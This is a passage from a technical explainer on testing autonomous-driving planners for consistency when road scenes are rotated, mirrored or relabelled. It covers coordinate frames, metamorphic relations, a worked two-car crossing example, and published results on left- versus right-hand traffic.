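# Robustness of Autonomous Driving Decisions to Rotated or Relabelled Road Scenes

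## What should stay the same when a road scene is turned or renamed

An autonomous driving system is software that reads a vehicle's sensors, works out what is on the road around it, and controls the steering, acceleration and braking. The vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. At a junction, the system has to choose a manoeuvre (yield, proceed or stop), then a path and a speed to carry it out. The choice should depend almost entirely on relative facts, such as how far away the other car is, how quickly the gap is closing and who has priority. It should not depend on whether the road runs north or east, or on the number the software gave the other car.

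Driving software stores positions as coordinates, passes road users along in lists, and refers to cameras and lanes by name, and a trained network can come to depend on any of these details. In *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a model that drives simulated traffic and ran it on a scene, then on the same scene turned by 90 degrees and moved 100 m. The simulated road users took clearly different paths, even though training had included turned and shifted scenes to prevent this. The model executed its highest-scoring action at every step instead of drawing one at random, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The evidence is a set of overlaid trajectories from simulated traffic, so it establishes that the fault can occur but very little about how common it is, especially in a complete vehicle.

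A paired test runs a system on an original scene and on a transformed copy, then compares the two outputs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the discrete decision differs. To tell which differences count as faults, we first need to know what data passes through the system and which coordinates that data is expressed in.

### From sensors to a path

Autoware, an open-source driving platform, is a convenient example because its documentation specifies its coordinate frames. A coordinate frame is an origin plus a set of axes, and each sensor has its own. Calibration determines where each sensor sits relative to the vehicle frame, base_link. Autoware's *Vehicle dimensions* places the origin of base_link on the ground below the centre of the rear axle, with x pointing forward and y to the left. Localisation then gives the vehicle's position and heading on the map. In Autoware's *Coordinate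 system*, the map axes point east, north and up, so coordinates begin to depend on compass direction at this step.

Perception turns raw sensor readings into objects. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, detectors find the position, shape and class of each road user. A tracker then matches detections over time, gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity, and a predictor extends each track into the future along the lanes of the map. By default, the tracker expresses motion in the map frame, according to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*. The planner therefore receives each car as a list entry with an ID, a class, a position, and a velocity with eastward and northward components.

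The planner also receives the map, the traffic-light states and a route, which Autoware represents as a sequence of lane IDs from start to destination. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, behaviour modules decide on lane changes, entering intersections and stopping at stop lines, while motion modules calculate the shape of the path and the speed along it. The output is a trajectory, usually ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second. According to *TF tree in Autoware*, an older design document from TIER IV, a company that develops the platform, most planning calculations happen in the map frame.

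Autoware's default planner follows hand-written rules, but users can switch to a learned one. Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware* (2026) takes tracked objects, map, route and signals and returns a trajectory and a turn-indicator command. Some other systems choose or explain a manoeuvre using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text.

Learned components often convert all coordinates from the map frame to a vehicle-centred frame before the network runs. *SynAD* (2025) places the ego vehicle at the origin with its heading along the y axis, while Autoware's vehicle frame has x pointing forward, so the choice of forward axis is a convention. *Equivariant Map and Agent Geometry for Autonomous Driving Motion Prediction* (2023) subtracts the vehicle's current position from every map point and then rotates the map to line up with the vehicle's heading.

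A scene-centred design uses one coordinate system for all road users, while an agent-centred design gives each road user its own frame. *MDG* (2026), for example, moves every track into a frame whose origin is that road user's last observed state. *SIMPL* (2024), a motion predictor that Autoware can load in place of its default, also gives lane segments their own frames and adds the relative position and heading of each pair of frames. If every input is converted this way, a turned scene produces the same numbers as the original, up to rounding. It is worth checking that every input is converted, since a single heading or map feature left in east-north coordinates makes the inputs depend on compass direction again.

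### Turning the whole scene

Scene rotation means turning the map, the route, the road users and all velocities together by one angle. Write T for a rotation by an angle α, anticlockwise, followed by a shift of a metres east and b metres north. A point then moves like this:

(x, y) → (x cos α − y sin α + a, x sin α + y cos α + b)

Velocities rotate with the scene but don't change when it is shifted, because moving everything 100 m east doesn't alter anyone's speed or direction. Headings increase by the rotation angle α. Speeds, vehicle lengths, lane widths and speed limits keep their values.

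The set of all such rotations and shifts of a flat plane is called SE(2), the special Euclidean group in two dimensions. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) explains that Euclidean geometry is about lengths and angles because rotations and shifts preserve them. Driving has this symmetry but no larger one, according to Xu and colleagues, because gravity makes the vertical direction different from the others and mirroring a scene would break the rule to keep right.

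Two properties cover what a system should do with a turned scene. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions. Let x be the whole scene and f the system. The system is invariant if, for every T in the set and every scene,

f(Tx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(Tx) = T f(x)

A decision such as "yield" should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when the scene is turned. The turn-indicator command should also be invariant, because a left turn is still a left turn in the rotated scene. A path in map coordinates should be equivariant, meaning that it turns with the scene. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the scene leaves the output unchanged.

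Whether a path should stay the same or turn with the scene depends on the coordinate frame the planner uses. "Brake to a halt 15 m ahead" describes a path in the vehicle's own frame, so it should be invariant. Xu and colleagues' proposed traffic model uses both forms. Its network outputs invariant actions, which a motion model unrolls into trajectories that turn with the scene.

*What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026), which studies robot motion planning in general, defines a task as a start, a goal and a set of obstacles. When the same motion T is applied to all of them, the set of solutions moves with them, so S(TP) = T S(P), where P is the task and S(P) its solutions. This symmetry of the task follows from geometry, but testing can show whether a trained planner also has it. The route has to turn with the scene, because turning the cars but not the destination creates a different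 task, and a changed decision there doesn't show that the planner lacks the symmetry. Hagedorn, Milich and Condurache (2024), in *Pioneering SE(2)-Equivariant Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving*, set the corresponding condition for a road planner. Its inputs are the past tracks of all vehicles and the ego vehicle's route, and its output path must turn and shift exactly as they do.

If a planner draws its plans at random, a turned plan should be as likely in the turned scene as the original plan is in the original scene. Two single runs may still differ by chance, so a tester also runs the identical scene twice. The flip rate or path difference between these identical runs is the noise floor, and only an excess over it counts against the system.

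### One crossing, worked through

In one example, two roads cross at (0, 0), with x pointing east and y pointing north. The ego vehicle is at (0, −20), heading north at 10 m/s. Another car is at (15, 0), heading west at 5 m/s. If the scene turns 90 degrees anticlockwise about the crossing, with no shift, the formula above reduces to (x, y) → (−y, x).

| | Original scene | Turned scene |
|---|---|---|
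| Ego position | (0, −20) m | (20, 0) m |
| Ego velocity | (0, 10) m/s, north | (−10, 0) m/s, west |
| Other car's position | (15, 0) m | (0, 15) m |
| Other car's velocity | (−5, 0) m/s, west | (0, −5) m/s, south |
| Distance between them | √(15² + 20²) = 25 m | √(20² + 15²) = 25 m |
| Ego reaches the crossing after | 20 / 10 = 2 s | 20 / 10 = 2 s |
| Other car reaches it after | 15 / 5 = 3 s | 15 / 5 = 3 s |
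| Other car as seen from the ego vehicle | 20 m ahead, 15 m to the right | 20 m ahead, 15 m to the right |
| Closest approach at constant speed | 4.5 m, after 2.2 s | 4.5 m, after 2.2 s |

Turning the scene has changed all four position and velocity entries, but everything a driver would use to decide is the same, including the side the other car comes from. Under a priority-to-the-right rule, the ego vehicle has to yield in the original scene, so it also has to yield in the turned one.

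A one-second gap between arrivals leaves little room. If the coordinates mark the centres of two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and neither brakes, their bodies clear each other by about 25 cm. A planner that yields when heading north but proceeds when the same scene is rotated so that it heads west has made a dangerous choice in one of the two runs.

Unlike the decision, the path should turn with the scene. Suppose the planner stops the ego vehicle 5 m short of the crossing in the original scene, at (0, −5). In the turned scene, an equivariant planner stops it at (5, 0), again 5 m short. A tester who compared the raw map coordinates would find the two stopping points 7.1 m apart and wrongly report a fault. To compare the paths, the tester first has to turn the second one back or put both into the ego vehicle's frame, where each stopping point lies 15 m straight ahead.

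### Renaming without moving anything

Relabelling leaves the physical scene alone and changes names or list order. Three kinds matter here, and they touch different parts of a system.

**Direction words and axes.** Turning the map's axes 90 degrees clockwise while the cars stay where they are gives the same coordinates as turning the crossing 90 degrees anticlockwise. The x axis now points south and the y axis east, so the ego vehicle is at (20, 0) even though it hasn't moved. A planner that receives only coordinates cannot distinguish the two cases, so one test covers both. With cameras, the two cases differ because new axes don't change the image, whereas turning the scene changes the side the sun shines on unless the tester turns the sun as well.

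A tester can apply the same renaming to a prompt that describes the crossing in words, by simultaneously replacing every north with west, west with south, south with east and east with north. Changing only "north" would describe a different scene, possibly one where a car drives off the road.

**Identifiers and order of road users.** Whether the tracker labels the approaching car 7 or 12 depends on when the car came into range and on how the software hands out numbers. List order is just as arbitrary. The road users around the ego vehicle form a set, and a set has no order, as Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, put at the start of their account. Software still has to write the set down in some order. Let X be a table with one row per road user and P an operation that shuffles the rows. A decision should satisfy

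f(PX) = f(X)

which is permutation invariance. A component that outputs one prediction per road user should instead satisfy F(PX) = P F(X): shuffle the input rows and the predictions come out in the same shuffled order, each still attached to the right car. That is permutation equivariance.

However, the order of many lists in a driving system matters. Shuffling a route's lane IDs or a track's time steps destroys the route or track. Lane IDs can still be renamed, as long as the map and the route are updated to match.

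Autoware's default traffic-light recognition runs on cameras called camera6 and camera7. These numbers don't indicate where the cameras point, so a tester may change them freely if every reference changes too. The older TIER IV design recommends names such as camera_front, which do indicate direction. If a tester swaps the names "front" and "rear" on images given to a vision-language model, the model receives false information about the scene, and it would be odd to count a changed answer as a failure.

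Relabelling includes changes to the answer options, because a driving model often replies with a letter. If a tester offers "A: yield, B: proceed" and then swaps the letters, a model that first answered A should now answer B, since the manoeuvre should stay the same. Comparing letters would count this consistent decision as a flip and miss a real one, so the tester has to translate each letter into its manoeuvre before counting flips.

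### Testing without an answer key

A conventional test compares an output with the right answer. Software engineers call the mechanism that decides whether the output is correct an oracle, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. The problem is serious in driving. *AutoMT* (2025) observes that traffic is too varied for anyone to list every expected outcome, and *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a major bottleneck. Even for the small crossing above, people could disagree about exactly where the ego vehicle should stop and how hard it should brake.

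Metamorphic testing checks how outputs relate to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the target function over two or more inputs and their outputs. Their example is a program that finds the shortest path between points a and b in a large network whose links run both ways. Checking that a path is the shortest could mean generating every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially. But the shortest path from b to a must be the same length as the one from a to b, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the lengths. If they differ, the program is faulty.

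The original input is called the source, and the input built from it is called the follow-up. Researchers already use metamorphic testing on driving systems, mostly with changes other than rotation or relabelling. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) splits each relation into an input part, such as adding a pedestrian in the ego vehicle's field of view, and an output part that the system's behaviour must satisfy. For scene rotation, the input part is to turn everything by α, and the output part is that the decision stays the same while the path turns with the scene.

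Chen and colleagues point out that relations need not be equalities. When a pedestrian is added, the most one can reasonably demand is an inequality, such as that the vehicle doesn't go faster, and someone has to judge whether it slowed down enough. Rotating the scene requires no such judgement because the decision should not change.

The method has a good record elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report that one very simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code). Results for driving systems will be less clear-cut, because a compiled program either behaves like its counterpart on a given input or doesn't, while a driving system's output can vary between identical runs.

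### Consistency is not correctness

A driving system can be perfectly consistent and still drive badly. One that always stops has a flip rate of zero, because it still stops when the scene is turned, the cars are shuffled or the cameras are renamed, but it never completes a trip. One that never yields is just as consistent, and at the example crossing it passes 25 cm in front of the other car in every orientation. In the terms Chen and colleagues use, metamorphic relations are necessary properties of a correct system but not sufficient ones, since many incorrect systems also satisfy them.

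When only one manoeuvre is acceptable, a decision that changes after the scene is rotated or relabelled must be wrong in at least one version, even if the tester doesn't know which. But at a crossing where the other car is 200 m away, yielding and proceeding may both be safe. A change there still shows that the decision depended on something irrelevant, which is a design fault, but it isn't evidence of danger on that road.

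Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program revealed at least 90 per cent of the faults that a full oracle could detect. They also caution that most such experiments used small or medium-sized programs. I think the diversity of the relations is important, because a planner that misjudges every car's speed by the same factor will pass a hundred rotation tests. A flip rate should therefore be reported with collisions and progress along the route, measured on the same scenes.

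## Choosing changes that ought to leave the decision alone

Before running a paired test, the tester must be able to justify the claim that the change gives the system no reason to decide differently. If that claim is false, the test will count correct driving as a fault. One way to check is to list the facts a careful driver would use in the scene, such as distances, speeds, priority, visibility and stopping distance, and see whether the change alters any of them. If it does, the tester can't assume the decision should stay the same, although some other relation between the two decisions may still hold.

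For many metamorphic relations, choosing changes that should not affect the driving decision takes expert judgement. *AutoMT* generates relations from written traffic rules. In its evaluation, three specialists in metamorphic testing used a five-point scale to rate how well each relation matched its rule. A follow-up scene counted as invalid if it failed any of three yes-or-no checks. With scene rotation, the main risk is practical, because the tester may rotate nearly everything but miss something.

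### What has to turn together

Speeds, sizes and speed limits keep their values in a turned scene, and Xu and colleagues' traffic model treats the curvature and boundary type of each map segment in the same way. For a rotation by an angle α, the full checklist is:

- Map: turn lane centre lines, boundaries, stop lines and crossings, along with each lane's direction of travel.
- Route: turn the destination and every waypoint stored as coordinates. Lane IDs stay as they are.
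- Positions: turn every road user and fixed obstacle about the same point, including the past positions in each track.
- Headings: add α to every heading, including the ego vehicle's, and wrap the result, so that 350° plus 90° becomes 80°.
- Velocities: turn velocity and acceleration vectors, but don't shift them.
- Signals: turn the direction that each traffic light and sign faces, and keep each light's colour attached to the same approach road.
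- Text: replace all compass words at once, and leave "left", "right", "ahead" and "behind" alone.
- Surroundings: turn the sun and the slope of the ground if the system can sense them.

Two checks will find most mistakes. Turning the copy back by −α should recover the original numbers, up to rounding. The other check concerns the side on which each road user appears. Let (h_x, h_y) be the ego vehicle's heading, written as a vector of length one, and (d_x, d_y) the vector from the ego vehicle to the other road user. Then

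h_x d_y − h_y d_x

is the other road user's distance to the left of the ego vehicle's line of travel, and a negative value means it is on the right. In the two-car example, the result is −15 m both before and after the quarter turn.

The sign matters because it is easy to mirror a scene when trying to rotate it. Swapping the x and y columns produces a mirror image, but it looks like a 90-degree turn because roads that ran north now run east. The scene still passes the first check, since swapping the columns again restores the original. For the mirrored scene, the formula gives +15 m.

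### Mirroring and the side of traffic

Reflecting the two-car example across its north–south road changes (x, y) to (−x, y). The ego vehicle stays in place, but the other car now starts 15 m west of the crossing and drives east. The cars are still 25 m apart and would reach the crossing one second apart, but the other car now comes from the left. Under a priority-to-the-right rule, the ego vehicle had to yield before the reflection and may proceed after it. A planner that changes its decision has applied the rule correctly, but a test that requires the same decision in both scenes would report it as faulty.

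To restore the symmetry, the tester has to mirror the traffic rules along with the road. If the mirrored traffic keeps left and gives way to vehicles from the left, the ego vehicle has to yield again. Moving traffic to the left-hand side isn't enough, because a country where traffic keeps left may still give priority to vehicles from the right, in which case the ego vehicle would not have to yield.

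The *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty also known as the Vienna Convention, requires drivers at an ordinary intersection to give way to vehicles approaching from their right in states where traffic keeps right. It lets states where traffic keeps left set their own priority rules at intersections. A tester therefore has to look up the rule for each left-hand traffic country instead of inferring it from the side of traffic.

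Many of the treaty's other rules mirror automatically because they don't use the words "left" and "right". The *Convention on Road Traffic* defines the side "appropriate to the direction of traffic" as the right-hand side if oncoming vehicles pass on the driver's left, and as the left-hand side otherwise. Drivers keep near the edge on that side and normally overtake on the other, so both rules switch sides when traffic does. Searching a rule set or a planner's code for "left" and "right" is a quick way to find rules that don't mirror automatically.

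Map files need the same care. OpenDRIVE, a map format for driving simulators published by the standards organisation ASAM (2026), gives each road a rule attribute for right-hand or left-hand traffic (*10.1 Introduction to roads*) and derives each lane's default direction from it (*11.2 Lane groups*). With right-hand traffic, lanes to the right of the road's reference line run forwards and lanes to the left run backwards. If a tester mirrors the coordinates but forgets to change the attribute, every car ends up in a lane that the map reserves for oncoming traffic. Scenario scripts can avoid this problem by not naming a side. ASAM's *8.12 Road abstraction classes* describes a function that returns the outer side of the road, which is the right under right-hand traffic and the left otherwise.

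In a correctly mirrored pair, "yield" stays "yield" but "turn left" becomes "turn right". The steering angle changes sign, and so does lane curvature if the map distinguishes left bends from right bends.

Mirroring causes fewer problems for pedestrians. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) mirrors a map and a pedestrian's past track, then checks whether the predicted path is mirrored too. This test is mostly reasonable because no priority-to-the-right rule applies to pedestrians. But the Convention recommends that pedestrians walking on the carriageway keep to the side opposite the one traffic uses, so a predictor that has learned this habit could justifiably break the symmetry.

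Camera images are harder to mirror convincingly, since reflecting a photograph also reverses the lettering on every sign. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) adapted a steering network from US roads to left-hand driving and found that training on mirrored US images alone led to misinterpretations. Training on mirrored images before fine-tuning on real recordings did help, with a mean squared steering error about 16 per cent lower than after fine-tuning the original US network.

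### Left-hand and right-hand traffic in Boston and Singapore

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared six driving policies on 88 camera frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and 148 from Singapore, where it keeps left. The policies are trained networks that plan a path from sensor data, and some also process language. The dataset and sensor rig were the same for both cities, but the roads, buildings and signs differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the side of traffic.

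They made two edited copies of each frame, one with a pedestrian removed and one with a night-style appearance, then measured how far the planned path moved. They did not mirror or rotate anything. The comparisons within each frame are controlled, unlike the comparison between cities.

Before computing any Singapore results, Yang and colleagues fixed seven predictions based on the Boston frames. Four of them held for the five policies that qualified for this part of the study. The policies kept much the same order in how far they planned to drive (rank correlation 0.90), but less so in how steady their plans stayed when an irrelevant pedestrian disappeared (0.60). Only 60 per cent of the individual measurements stayed within their Boston confidence intervals, and the side of the road that traffic uses is just one of many possible reasons. Most of the policies weren't new to Singapore, since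 Yang and colleagues treat a separate set of Singapore scenes as within the training distribution of all but one of the six.

A cleaner experiment compares driving in a city with driving in its mirror image. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, using policies that take maps and nearby vehicles as input, without cameras. They trained one policy to imitate drivers in Boston and another to imitate drivers in Singapore. They then ran each policy in the other city, first on the original map and then on a mirrored one. Success meant reaching the goal within the time limit.

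| Policy trained in | Success in its own city | Success in the other city | Success in the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring recovered less than 2 points of a shortfall of at least 13. The figures have no error bars, so the gain could be noise. A score for how closely the driving resembled human driving fell slightly in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that road geometry, junction layout and traffic density account for more of the loss than which side of the road traffic drives on.

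A change in which side of the road traffic uses can still cause a crash in an individual scene. In one Boston run, the Singapore-trained policy kept to the left, and a vehicle it controlled collided head-on with oncoming traffic after 3.6 seconds.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, found almost no penalty for leaving Singapore out of training. Their policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. They also used a safety score that takes the worst of several measures, including driving in the correct direction. Persistent driving in the oncoming lane would have lowered this score, yet Singapore was among the highest-scoring cities.

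The disagreement may come from training. Wang and colleagues' policies in the mirroring test were trained to copy human drivers, while Wu and colleagues' policies learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress along whatever lanes the map provided. The second kind of training gives a policy less incentive to memorise a side. But the two groups used different simulators and scores, and each of Wu and colleagues' figures averages only about 100 scenarios. Neither set of scores directly measures who gives way at a crossing, the decision that mirroring reverses in the two-car example.

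### Sun, slope, road names and local law

If a tester rotates the roads and cars but not the sun, the ego vehicle may face glare. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) cite a press report of a self-driving car that crashed during testing in 2014. According to the report, the sensors failed to detect signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the sun's direction and rain. Slowing down in glare is correct, since the Convention requires drivers to slow when visibility is poor. To test direction alone, the tester should also rotate the sun's bearing by α and keep its height the same, so that the shadows fall across the same lanes.

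Published tests differ on how a change of lighting should affect driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation in which the ego vehicle should slow down when day becomes night. Yang and colleagues treat their night-style edit as irrelevant to driving, and Tian and colleagues expect the steering angle to stay about the same in any light. Scoring path and speed separately makes these positions easier to reconcile, because the correct lane is the same at night but a lower speed is defensible.

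Three of Yang and colleagues' policies did badly by either standard, because they planned to drive faster in the darkened frames, one of them by 37 per cent. Poor visibility is unlikely to explain most of the increase in speed, since an independent detector still found the pedestrian in about 90 per cent of those frames.

When a tester rotates a road, its slope must also rotate. On steep roads where two vehicles can't easily pass, the *Convention on Road Traffic* normally requires the downhill driver to pull in. If the tester turns such a road by 180 degrees but leaves the terrain in place, an ego vehicle that was climbing is now descending and should pull in. Its stopping distance also changes. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops in 10 m on level ground. On a 10 per cent slope, gravity adds or removes about 1 m/s², so the same braking effort stops the car in about 8 m uphill and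 12 m downhill.

When a test rotates the scene, an instruction to "head north" has to change, but road names are identifiers and should stay the same in the route, on the map and on the sign. If the tester mechanically replaces every compass word, "turn onto North Street" becomes "turn onto West Street", which may be a different road or may not exist. Some motorway names contain a compass direction that drivers also use to navigate. The tester can leave such a name unchanged everywhere, but should record that it no longer matches the direction of the road.

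Local law matters mainly when a tester shifts a scene. Moving it 100 m is harmless on most roads, but a large shift can put it in another country, where different rules apply if the system looks them up by location. ASAM's *6.4 Header* gives the example of rural speed limits of 100 km/h in Germany and 80 km/h in the Netherlands, and notes that only some countries allow a right turn at a red light. OpenDRIVE can store such national defaults once for a whole map, so a tester can keep them fixed while moving everything else. Rotation can also matter, because some laws refer to compass directions. If a sign bans parking on the north side of a street, its wording has to change when the street is rotated, or the ban will apply to the wrong kerb.

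### Tilting the picture and turning one car

DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, is an early example of metamorphic testing for driving networks, and rotation is one of its transformations. It rotates the camera image in its own plane by 3 to 30 degrees, which tilts the horizon as if the car had rolled to one side. Scene rotation instead turns the ego vehicle together with the road and everything around it, so the camera records the same image as before, provided that the sun and the distant background turn too.

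DeepTest tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. A tilted image can call for different steering, and Tian and colleagues concede that not every violation under a large rotation is a bug. To allow for this, they measured error against human steering and counted a violation only when the squared error on a changed image exceeded λ times the average on the original images. They also discarded any simple transformation whose average squared error differed from the original average by more than a threshold ε. With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 330 violations for simple image changes, 13 of them from rotation. Tian and colleagues inspected the 330 manually and judged 27 to be false alarms.

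Using the second filter in a test of scene rotation would be a mistake. If a planner failed on every westbound scene, its average error would be much larger on scenes turned to face west, and the filter would discard that rotation. The tester has to justify a change based on the road and its rules, before seeing how the system responds.

Turning the camera on its mount is a separate test. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) includes a relation for this test, in which the detected objects change orientation but none appear or disappear.

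Turning only one object changes its orientation relative to the rest of the scene. If the other car in the two-car example is turned 180 degrees, it drives away from the crossing and the ego vehicle no longer has to yield to it. Turning a parked car in place can show whether a detector recognises it from another angle, but the planner's decision may rightly change, for instance because the car now sticks out into the lane.

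### Transformations and expected outputs

| Transformation | Expected output | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Turn or shift everything on the checklist | Same manoeuvre and turn signal; a path in map coordinates turns or shifts with the scene | Signs or laws worded by compass direction; rules that the system looks up by location |
| Rename the map axes or all compass words together | Same manoeuvre; the path uses the new axes or words | Road names that contain a compass word |
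| Renumber or reorder road users | Same manoeuvre; each prediction stays with its road user | Lists whose order has meaning, such as routes and time steps |
| Mirror the scene but keep the law | No general relation; the two-car example changes from yield to proceed | Predicted walking paths should mostly mirror |
| Mirror the scene, the side of traffic and the priority rule | "Yield" stays "yield"; left and right swap in turns, steering and path | Countries whose real priority rule isn't the mirrored one; reversed lettering in camera images |
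| Turn the scene but leave the sun | Same lane and manoeuvre while visibility is good; speed may fall in glare | Planners that receive only object lists and maps should show no effect |
| Turn the road but leave the slope | Depends on the new gradient | Level ground, where the decision should stay the same |
| Apply another country's law | Whatever the new law requires | Rules that both countries share |
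| Tilt the camera picture | Roughly the same steering for small tilts | Large tilts, where the correct steering is unclear |
| Turn one road user in place | The tester has to work it out for each scene | Road users too far away to affect the decision |

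## Finding where direction and order enter a planner that works from object lists

A planner that works from object lists receives numeric data on the position, heading and velocity of each road user, the lanes of the map, and the route. Seven features of such planners can make the output depend on compass direction, distance from the map's origin or list order. No single transformation exposes all seven, and a test that uses only quarter turns can miss several.

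| Feature of the planner | Change likely to expose it | Change likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates as network inputs | Any large turn or long shift | Shuffling the list |
| Training roads that run in a few directions | A 45-degree turn | A 90-degree turn |
| Headings that jump from +180 to −180 degrees | A turn that leaves a road user heading close to 180 degrees | A turn that leaves every heading far from the jump |
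| Square grids | A 45-degree turn | A 90-degree turn about the grid's centre |
| Rounding far from the origin | A shift of thousands of kilometres | A shift of 100 m |
| A limit on the number of objects | A shuffle when two objects are equally far away | A shuffle when every object fits |
| Candidate paths with nearly equal scores | Almost any change | The same change in a scene with a clear winner |

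### Map coordinates as network inputs

Suppose engineers train a network only on northbound approaches to the example crossing, where the ego vehicle starts at (0, −20). The distance to the crossing always equals −y on these approaches, so training can produce a unit that calculates −y and ignores x. In the original scene, the unit outputs 20 m. After the quarter turn, the ego vehicle is at (20, 0) and the unit outputs 0 m, as if the vehicle had already reached the crossing.

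More varied training data helps, but *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* points out that a network trained on world coordinates has to relearn the same motion at every position and orientation. Planners that search or optimise over the geometry directly don't have this problem.

Recent learned planners still commonly convert their inputs to the ego vehicle's frame first. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) does this with scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving in world coordinates. *FactorDrive* (2026) converts velocities, headings and lane centre lines as well as positions.

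To keep another car's coordinates the same when the scene is turned, the software has to subtract the ego vehicle's position and also rotate by its heading. With subtraction alone, the other car in the example is at (15, 20) before the quarter turn and (−20, 15) after it. With both steps, it is 20 m ahead and 15 m to the right both times. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give their policy the relative positions of other vehicles, but also the ego vehicle's x and y coordinates and heading. Those three numbers would change if a tester turned the scene.

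### One frame for the scene or one for each road user

An agent-centred model repeats the full conversion for every road user. In the other car's frame, for instance, the ego vehicle is 15 m ahead and 20 m to the left. A scene-centred model uses one frame for both cars, so it has to learn that the same driving behaviour can appear at any angle.

A scene-centred model can still pass a scene rotation test if its single coordinate frame follows the ego vehicle's position and heading rather than the map's axes.

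*Narrowing the coordinate-frame gap in behavior prediction models* (Su, Douillard and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs for predicting where road users will go. Error is the average distance over time between the real path and the closest predicted path. The team, mostly from the driverless-car company Waymo, also trained scene-centred models to imitate the agent-centred model's predictions, a technique called distillation. The last column gives the lowest error among the distilled models.

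| Dataset | Agent-centred | Scene-centred | Scene-centred, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 0.676 m | 0.757 m | 0.710 m |
| Argoverse | 0.816 m | 0.931 m | 0.853 m |
| Waymo in-house | 0.524 m | 0.558 m | 0.545 m |

The scene-centred model's error was 6 to 14 per cent higher than the agent-centred model's. The difference in frame may not explain the whole gap, because the scene-centred model also divided the world into grid cells, while the agent-centred one represented lanes as lines. Distillation closed more than half of the gap on the two public datasets without changing the frame. Su and colleagues didn't rotate any scenes, so these figures don't measure how much either model depends on direction.

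Part of the gap may come from the amount of training data. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2024) argue in *SceneMotion* that a scene-centred model gets one training example per scene, while an agent-centred model gets one per road user. Their own training batches of 28 scenes contain 224 agent-centred examples. Scene-centred models also tend to be less accurate for road users far from the ego vehicle, according to *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025).

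Engineers still use scene-centred models because they are fast. Su and colleagues estimate that an agent-centred model's computation grows as n(n + m) for n road users and m map elements, which gives 60,000 combinations for 100 road users and 500 map elements. Their distilled models were up to 15 times more efficient in busy scenes.

### Training roads that run in a few directions

If a planner reads map coordinates, the directions of its training roads matter. *Urban Spatial Order* (2018) measured street bearings in 100 cities and sorted them into 36 bins of 10 degrees. It then calculated the entropy H of each city's bearings, which is high when streets spread evenly over the bins, and converted it to a score:

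φ = 1 − ((H − 1.386) / (3.584 − 1.386))²

The constants are the entropies of a perfect grid and a perfectly even spread, so the grid scores 1 and the even spread scores 0. Miami, with an entropy of 2.341, scores 0.811. Las Vegas scores 0.542, Boston 0.026, Pittsburgh 0.018 and Singapore 0.005. In 49 of the cities, the four most common bins are centred on north, east, south and west.

In Chicago, the most grid-like city, most streets fall into four direction bins that cover only 40 of the 360 degrees. A planner trained there on map coordinates would get few examples of diagonal roads. Rotating a scene by 45 degrees would therefore produce roads that are rare in its training data, whereas rotating it by 90 degrees would not, because that maps the grid onto itself.

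City-wide scores can mislead because a test fleet drives only some of the streets. *RoCA* (2025) notes that nuScenes, a public driving dataset, comes from Boston and Singapore. Both cities score close to zero, but some Boston neighbourhoods, such as Back Bay, have grids, and a fleet that stayed there would record far fewer street directions.

A tester should also check what a developer means by training on rotated data. *DriveSuprim* (2025) shifts and crops camera images to simulate an ego vehicle that has turned relative to the road, then rotates the recorded path to match. This teaches the planner to recover from an unusual heading in its lane, whereas scene rotation doesn't change the vehicle's heading relative to its lane.

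### Headings near 180 degrees

Software often stores headings as numbers between −180 and +180 degrees. Two cars with headings of 179 and −179 degrees point almost the same way, but subtracting the numbers gives 358.

The quarter turn in the two-car example happens to put the ego vehicle's heading at the jump, taking it from 90 to 180 degrees anticlockwise from east. If the measured heading then varies by 0.1 degrees either way, the stored value can switch between 179.9 and −179.9. A network unit that multiplies heading by 0.01 would then change its output by about 3.6. When the car heads north, the same variation changes the output by only 0.002.

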